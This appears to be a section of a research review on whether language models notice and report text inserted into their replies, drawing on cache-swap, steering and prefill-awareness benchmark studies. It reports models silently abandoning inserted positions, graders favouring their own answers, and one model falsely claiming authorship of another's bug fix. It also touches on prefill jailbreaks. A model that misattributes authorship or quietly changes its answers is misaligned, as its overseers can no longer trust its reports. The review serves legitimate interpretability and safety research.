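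The instruct model had higher entropy after the open prompt in every domain, and the base model showed the opposite pattern. One sentence in section 3.2 of the paper states the reverse for the instruct model. This is almost certainly an error, because it contradicts the caption of the results figure, the opening of the same section and the discussion.

Asvin G. and Lindsey attribute the instruct model's higher entropy to a conflict with its intended topic. They suggest that in the base model, the prefill narrows an otherwise open-ended answer. But both conditions contained the same prefill, so the comparison does not measure how much the prefill narrows the answer. Measuring that would require a third condition with the open prompt and no prefill.

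The instruct model's result also has an alternative explanation, which is that the prefill may have clashed with the form the model had learned for such answers, whatever the topic. "Haggis is" is an abrupt reply to "Think of a food". In one of the paper's transcripts, Llama answers a similar request with "The concept I've chosen to explain is" before naming the topic. Prefilling "The food I've chosen is haggis" would keep the usual form and change only the topic, while prefilling the food the model is most likely to choose, in the abrupt form, would change only the form.

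The prefills were only a few tokens long, yet they changed an average taken over nearly 300 tokens. We can't tell from the average whether the effect lasted through the answer or was large for the first few dozen tokens and then faded, as with Gemma's reasoning.

### Which models and training methods the tests cover

Nearly all the single-token, steering and topic experiments used Llama-3.1-70B, with short general questions or web passages, and none involved tool use.

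Llama's training also limits what these experiments can show about reinforcement learning. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Llama's developers used SFT, in which models wrote many of the target answers, followed by DPO. They tried PPO, an on-policy reinforcement learning algorithm, but found that DPO needed less computation and performed better. The preference pairs came mostly from the best models of earlier training rounds, so they resembled the model's own output more closely than a public dataset would. The chat-specific decline in entropy and the topic commitment therefore arose without on-policy reinforcement learning, but the post-training data wasn't purely other people's text either.

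No one appears to have run the appended-token or steering tests on successive checkpoints of one model, but output entropy has been measured by training stage. On story prompts, *LLM Probability Concentration* reports that SFT lowered the branching factor of one openly released series of models from 4.05 to 2.35, and that DPO and PPO, each applied to the SFT model, both lowered it to about 2.17. In nats, that is a drop of 0.54 from SFT and another 0.08 from either later method. In OLMo 2, the larger drop came from SFT at 7B (42%, against 20% for DPO) but from DPO at 13B (26%, against 15% for SFT). We can tell from these figures when the distributions narrowed, but not when the intercept β became negative or whether reinforcement learning changes the slope.

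## Whether models notice and report inserted text

A surprising word inserted into a model's reply changes the model's later predictions, but the model may still be unable to report that it didn't write the word. To report an insertion, it has to judge who wrote the text, and that judgment can depend on style, content or formatting as well as probability. Most experiments ask the model directly whether someone altered its reply, while a few check whether it mentions the alteration unprompted.

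### Preference for predictable text and claims of authorship

The first evidence came from automated grading. Developers often use one language model to grade answers from several models, and these graders tend to favour their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka and Takahashi, 2024) attributes this to the answers' low perplexity, meaning that the grader finds them predictable. Compared with human graders, the models gave higher marks to low-perplexity answers, whether or not they had written them.

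*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) studied Llama3-8b-Instruct's explicit judgments about whether it had written a text. According to Asvin G. and Lindsey's summary, perplexity predicted these judgments poorly. Ackerman and Panickssery found a direction in the model's activations that controlled the judgments. Shifting the activations along this direction made the model claim or deny having written a text, depending on which way they were shifted.

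The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a grader can reward predictable text without judging who wrote it. Perplexity might therefore explain preferences but not claims of authorship. It also doesn't fully explain preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of graders comparing answers in different languages, found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between preference and the difference in log perplexity. Squaring those figures suggests that perplexity accounts for 9–16% of the variation in preference. The grader was also more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one, even when the difference in perplexity was the same.

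### Swapping the stored request

Asvin G. and Lindsey propose that a model's entropy and its stated verdict on whether its reply was prefilled depend on separate mechanisms. They tested this on Llama-3.1-70B with the eight pairs of open and specific prompts from their topic experiments. A system message told Llama that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its reply. Llama had to answer the question, check its answer for signs of inserted text, and end with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

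When a model processes a token, it stores numbers called keys and values in the KV cache, which it uses to process later tokens. The researchers replaced the entries for the user's request with entries from the paired prompt. For example, after Llama freely chose a food and wrote about it, they made the cached request resemble a request to describe haggis. They did not change the words of the reply.

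Before the swap, Llama correctly answered "not prefilled". In all eight domains, the swap changed this answer to "prefilled" for at least one of the timings tried. Swapping at the first token of the reply changed it in five domains.

The opposite change also worked. In five domains, when a short prefill such as "Haggis is" followed an open request, Llama gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. Swapping in the record of the matching specific request lowered that probability to 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 in the other four domains.

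Asvin G. and Lindsey got these results even when they made the swap after the reply was complete. By then, Llama had processed the whole reply, and the swap did not change any record it had stored of how surprising each word was, so that record alone cannot determine the verdict. Llama evidently compares the reply with the request just before giving the verdict.

The researchers also tested whether the swap works through the internal directions they had linked to surprise and entropy. At each layer, they took the difference between what the model retrieved from the original request and what it retrieved from the swapped one, then split this difference into a part along those directions and a remainder. Adding only the first part did not change the verdict, while adding only the remainder had the full effect of the swap. Steering along the surprise directions had changed Llama's output entropy,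 so the signal that affects entropy is not the one that flips the verdict.

The split would be more convincing with a control that repeats the test using a random set of directions, the same size as the set of surprise directions. The surprise directions may contain only a small part of the difference, and any equally small part might have failed to change the verdict.

The verdict could still depend on likelihood in a broader sense. A reply is unlikely to start with "Haggis is" after an open request but likely to after a request to describe haggis, so Llama may be working out again how probable the reply was. The experiment shows that the verdict does not use the surprise signal the researchers had found. The researchers tested only one model and one kind of mismatch, between the topics of the request and the reply.

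The reasons a model gives for its verdict may not be the real ones. In one transcript, Llama justified a correct "prefilled" verdict by describing its first sentence as "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". In the swap experiments, the verdict changed even though the tone of the reply stayed the same.

### Making a model accept an inserted word

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models notice words inserted into their replies. He prefilled a reply with an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and in the next turn the model typically described the word as an accident. He then mimicked an earlier thought about bread by adding a pattern representing "bread" to the model's activations at a point before the prefill. With this change, the model accepted the word as intended. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

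Lindsey argues that to distinguish its own words from inserted ones, a model must estimate how likely it was to produce them. His result fits a surprisal account better than the cache-swap result does. Adding the concept of bread to the activations before the word appears probably makes "bread" more likely, so its surprisal would fall along with the model's tendency to disown it. Measuring the probability of "bread" with and without the added concept would show whether the word became more likely.

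Other experiments alter a model's activations instead of the text. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report that models detect a moderate share of these changes with no false alarms, and do so best as post-trained assistants. They conclude that post-training largely brings out this ability. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that open models can often detect that something is wrong without identifying what it is, and guess common concrete words such as "apple".

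### Replacing a word while the model writes

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested 19 open instruction-tuned models on 100 simple factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", software replaced it with an unrelated word or phrase, the same one throughout a reply, and let the model continue. For each question, the replacements were the names of 100 everyday objects, such as "scarf", and the phrase "Mandela effect", which refers to a shared false memory. A jury of three language models then labeled how the model reacted in each reply, sometimes with several labels.

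The table shows six of the models. The rise in surprisal is how much higher the average is over the eight tokens after each replacement than in an unaltered answer to the same question.

| Model | Rise in surprisal (nats) | Remarked on the odd word | Became incoherent or fixated | Still answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.54 | 13% | 97% | 12% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.40 | 3% | 82% | 28% |
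| Phi-4 | 0.30 | 1% | 62% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 0.19 | 42% | 84% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.18 | 46% | 76% | 48% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.06 | 1% | 79% | 36% |

Surprisal rose in all 19 models, but the models with the largest rises were not the ones that commented most often on the inserted text. The published figures give a correlation of −0.19 between the rise in surprisal and the rate of comments. With only 19 models, many of them related, the true relation could still be modestly positive, but is unlikely to be strongly so. Model family seems to matter more, since the five models that commented most were three Qwen2.5 models and two DeepSeek models built on Qwen2.5.

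Comparisons between related models do not show a consistent relation between the rise in surprisal and how often a model comments on the inserted text either. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B had a slightly larger rise than Qwen2.5-32B, the model it was built on, and commented more often (42% against 33%). Magistral-Small-24B, a reasoning model, had a smaller rise than Mistral-Small-24B, its sibling without reasoning training, but commented slightly more often (5% against 3%).

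The benchmark averages surprisal over the eight tokens after the inserted word and leaves out the word itself, so it does not measure the surprisal gap. The model writes those eight tokens and always picks the most likely one, so their surprisal mainly reflects how confident it is in its first choice. This makes the measure closer to output entropy. Some of the rise may not come from the replacement, because the words that normally follow "the" may be harder to predict than an average token. The results show that a model's loss of confidence poorly predicts whether it will comment. They do not show whether comments depend on how improbable "scarf" was.

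In fewer than 0.1% of replies, the model stated that one word had changed into another, and most of these replies came from Qwen2.5-14B. The models more often explained the odd word as a typo, a joke or a mistake by the user. The test made accurate reports difficult because the software kept replacing "the" in the model's comments about the problem. For example, Qwen2.5-32B wrote "Lantern is replaced with lantern" in one reply. To limit this, Cetoli did not replace the word in some cases where a model put it in quotation marks.

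### A benchmark built on trivial preferences

A model that rejects a harmful prefill may be refusing the content without noticing that someone else wrote it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, reduced this problem by using trivial choices, such as between indie games and blockbusters. GPT-5 wrote 1,527 questions, each in seven wordings, and the researchers kept only those where the tested model chose the same option every time. For Claude Opus 4.5, 652 questions remained.

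They then inserted text in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply. The text argued for one of the two options. They measured detection by whether the model answered "not me" when asked if someone had tampered with its text. They also measured what they call resistance, which is whether the model's final answer moved away from the inserted position.

When inserted text argued against its usual choice, Opus 4.5 flagged about 35% of the insertions in its reasoning or at the start of its answer, and 9% of the inserted earlier replies. It flagged none of the unaltered replies. Opus had written the inserted text itself when instructed to argue for the other option, so the same parameters had produced it under a different prompt, as in the persona experiments with Llama. Text from another model would probably have been more surprising to Opus.

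Wang and colleagues tested the effect of style by having other models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3.2, rephrase the insertions while keeping their arguments. This multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5. If a model flagged 20% of the original insertions, multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise that rate to 54%.

For the Claude models, whether the inserted text argued for or against the model's preference affected detection less than rephrasing did, multiplying the odds by 1.7 to 1.8. For Gemini 3 Flash, the same difference multiplied the odds by 3.7, and rephrasing had no effect. The other four models in the comparison flagged almost nothing.

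The rephrasing results are the best evidence here that models more easily report inserted text when its surprisal gap is larger, because another model's phrasing should usually be less probable under Claude. But rephrasing also adds stylistic features that a reader could notice without knowing Claude's probabilities. The experiment did not measure surprisal, so it cannot separate the effect of surprisal from the effect of style.

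### Returning to the usual answer without flagging the text

Preference had a much larger effect on resistance. In all eight models, text that opposed the model's usual choice was far more likely to lead to a different final answer, with odds ratios from 6.5 to 32. Rephrasing made little consistent difference. Detection accuracy and resistance were almost uncorrelated across models, insertion types and directions (correlation 0.08).

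A model can abandon an inserted position without reporting that it was inserted. Opus 4.5 did this in 28% of trials after reading an inserted earlier reply. It flagged the insertion and went along with it anyway in only 4%. In one example, the inserted reply chose upbeat pop as background music. When the user asked for a final answer, Opus chose lo-fi and did not mention the change.

The gap between resistance and detection was wider on questions about ethics and AI alignment. When text was inserted in its reasoning, Opus's resistance rose from 49% on the trivial questions to 87%, while its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67% to 53%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of inserted text flagged and the share of genuine text accepted, so 50% is chance. Opus usually treated the inserted argument as its own mistake or blamed a leading question. In one case it called the earlier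 reply "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

The text inserted on these questions argued for answers that Opus had never given in seven attempts, so Opus presumably assigned them low probability. Opus rejected most of these answers but rarely said that it had not written the text. This is some evidence that improbable content alone does not lead a model to report tampering.

Wang and colleagues also had another model rewrite the insertions in three absurd styles: pirate dialect, shouting in capitals and cute internet speech.

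| Model | Pirate | Capitals | Internet speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 88% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 20% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33% | 1% | 96% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.1% | 0% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 0% | 8% |

Pirate dialect and all-caps text must be very improbable as ordinary replies to these questions, so surprisal was almost certainly high at the start. Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek V3 still hardly ever flagged them. The researchers warn that such styles may lead a model to role-play, in which case it might treat the text as part of the role. The models may also have adjusted to the style within a few dozen tokens, as Llama did with its persona answers.

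### How the question and the formatting change the result

The wording of the question about authorship can affect detection as much as the inserted text does. In this comparison, Opus 4.5 detected insertions in its reasoning with 72% balanced accuracy when asked the standard question. Accuracy rose to 86% when the question explained prefilling and listed signs to look for, and to 96% when Opus could reason before answering. Detection of inserted earlier replies rose from near chance to about 70%. A question that did not mention prefilling lowered accuracy throughout. The inserted text had the same surprisal under every question, so the differences must come from how the model used the evidence.

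Warning Opus in the system message before it answered raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points. The warning also made Opus less consistent when nobody had tampered with the conversation. When such conversations included an earlier reply, Opus moved away from its own position 12% of the time, up from 1% without the warning.

Opus gave different reasons for its verdicts depending on where the insertion was. For altered reasoning, 97% of its explanations mentioned an odd structure, usually the visible tag that marks the reasoning, which Opus rarely writes for such casual questions. For altered openings, 77% mentioned an unfamiliar voice. For earlier replies, 69% mentioned the voice and 50% a contradiction, often between the inserted reply and Opus's final answer. That contradiction arises only because Opus returned to its usual choice, so the model can create part of the evidence for its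 verdict, and the surprisal of the inserted text cannot capture that part.

Longer transcripts contain many more clues that have nothing to do with authorship. Wang and colleagues found that Inspect, a program for running evaluations, had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that it had not written the text. Removing them lowered its attribution rate on ordinary chats from 34% to 10%, though on a small set of coding transcripts the rate rose by about 8 points. A detector based on surprisal might make the same mistake, since hidden tags are also improbable text.

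Whether the work in a transcript succeeded influenced some verdicts about who wrote it. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed as its own a bug fix that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written, adding "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all coding transcripts, including most of its own successful ones. A high detection rate therefore means little unless the model is also tested on transcripts it did write. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of transcripts in which an AI agent did something seriously harmful, but the researchers had no harmful transcripts of its own, so they couldn't estimate how often it would wrongly disown them.

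### Finding the reply that does not match its neighbours

In a further test, Wang and colleagues made 2,772 test items from 198 conversations in two public datasets, mostly by replacing one assistant reply. Fourteen models rated how likely a particular reply was to have come from a different source than the other assistant replies. Claude Opus 4.6 scored best, with an AUROC of 0.80 after the researchers excluded the 198 easiest items, in which the replacement came from an unrelated conversation.

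The task was to notice a mismatch between one assistant reply and the others. Opus 4.6 wrote neither the original replies nor the replacements, so this score is not evidence that it can recognize its own writing. Six of the tested models also wrote some of the replacements, but which of the six had written the text made little difference for any given model.

Three GPT models scored below 0.5, with GPT-4.1 Mini lowest at 0.34. They rated the original replies as more suspicious than the replacements. The replacements came from chat models, and their polished style may have seemed more familiar to another chat model than the rougher replies in the datasets. In one conversation with short, casual replies, GPT-4o-mini put the chance of tampering at 10% for a formal list it had generated itself. Claude Sonnet 4 put it at 85% for the same reply, citing the change of style. A judge that relied on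 its own surprisal could make the same mistake as GPT-4o-mini, although nobody has measured whether these replacements were less surprising than the originals.

Models that can detect a replacement rarely mention it unprompted. When asked only to continue the conversations, each of the 14 models referred to tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations. The models also continued normally at nearly the same rate whether or not a reply had been replaced.

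### What a wider surprisal gap predicts

The prefill benchmark does not compare a model's verdicts with a detector based on that model's own surprisal. Sleight of Word records surprisal after the replaced words but does not use it to predict which replies will contain a comment. Ackerman and Panickssery's finding comes closest to such a comparison, but it concerns one 8B model from 2024.

The comparison is feasible because several of the tested models are open. A researcher could calculate the mean surprisal of each genuine and inserted reply under the tested model, then calculate the AUROC this score achieves across all the replies. If surprisal separated the replies well and the model's verdicts did not, the model would be failing to report information present in its own probabilities. Comparing replies with similar surprisal would show what else affects the verdict.

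In theory, a surprisal gap is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to report inserted text. A model can accept text that a program with access to its probabilities would easily reject, as Qwen3-Coder may have done with the shouted replies. It can also correctly reject text with no surprisal gap, because an answer made of individually likely words can still contradict the rest of the conversation.

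Post-training widened Llama-3.1-8B's gap on Reddit messages, which should help an outside program distinguish them from Llama's own messages. Llama would not necessarily say more often that someone else had written them. It is reasonable to expect the Claude models to report inserted text more often when it differs more in style, but Gemini 3 Flash does not show this pattern.

Training may also change reporting directly. Lindsey notes that developers train models to resist prefills used in jailbreaks, which makes them better at noticing out-of-character replies. Such training could increase reports of inserted text without widening the surprisal gap. To find out which training stage has this effect, researchers would have to ask the released Olmo 3 checkpoints about the same inserted replies and measure each checkpoint's surprisal at them. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers track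 detection in their newest models. Recording surprisal in the same tests would show whether detection and surprisal change together.
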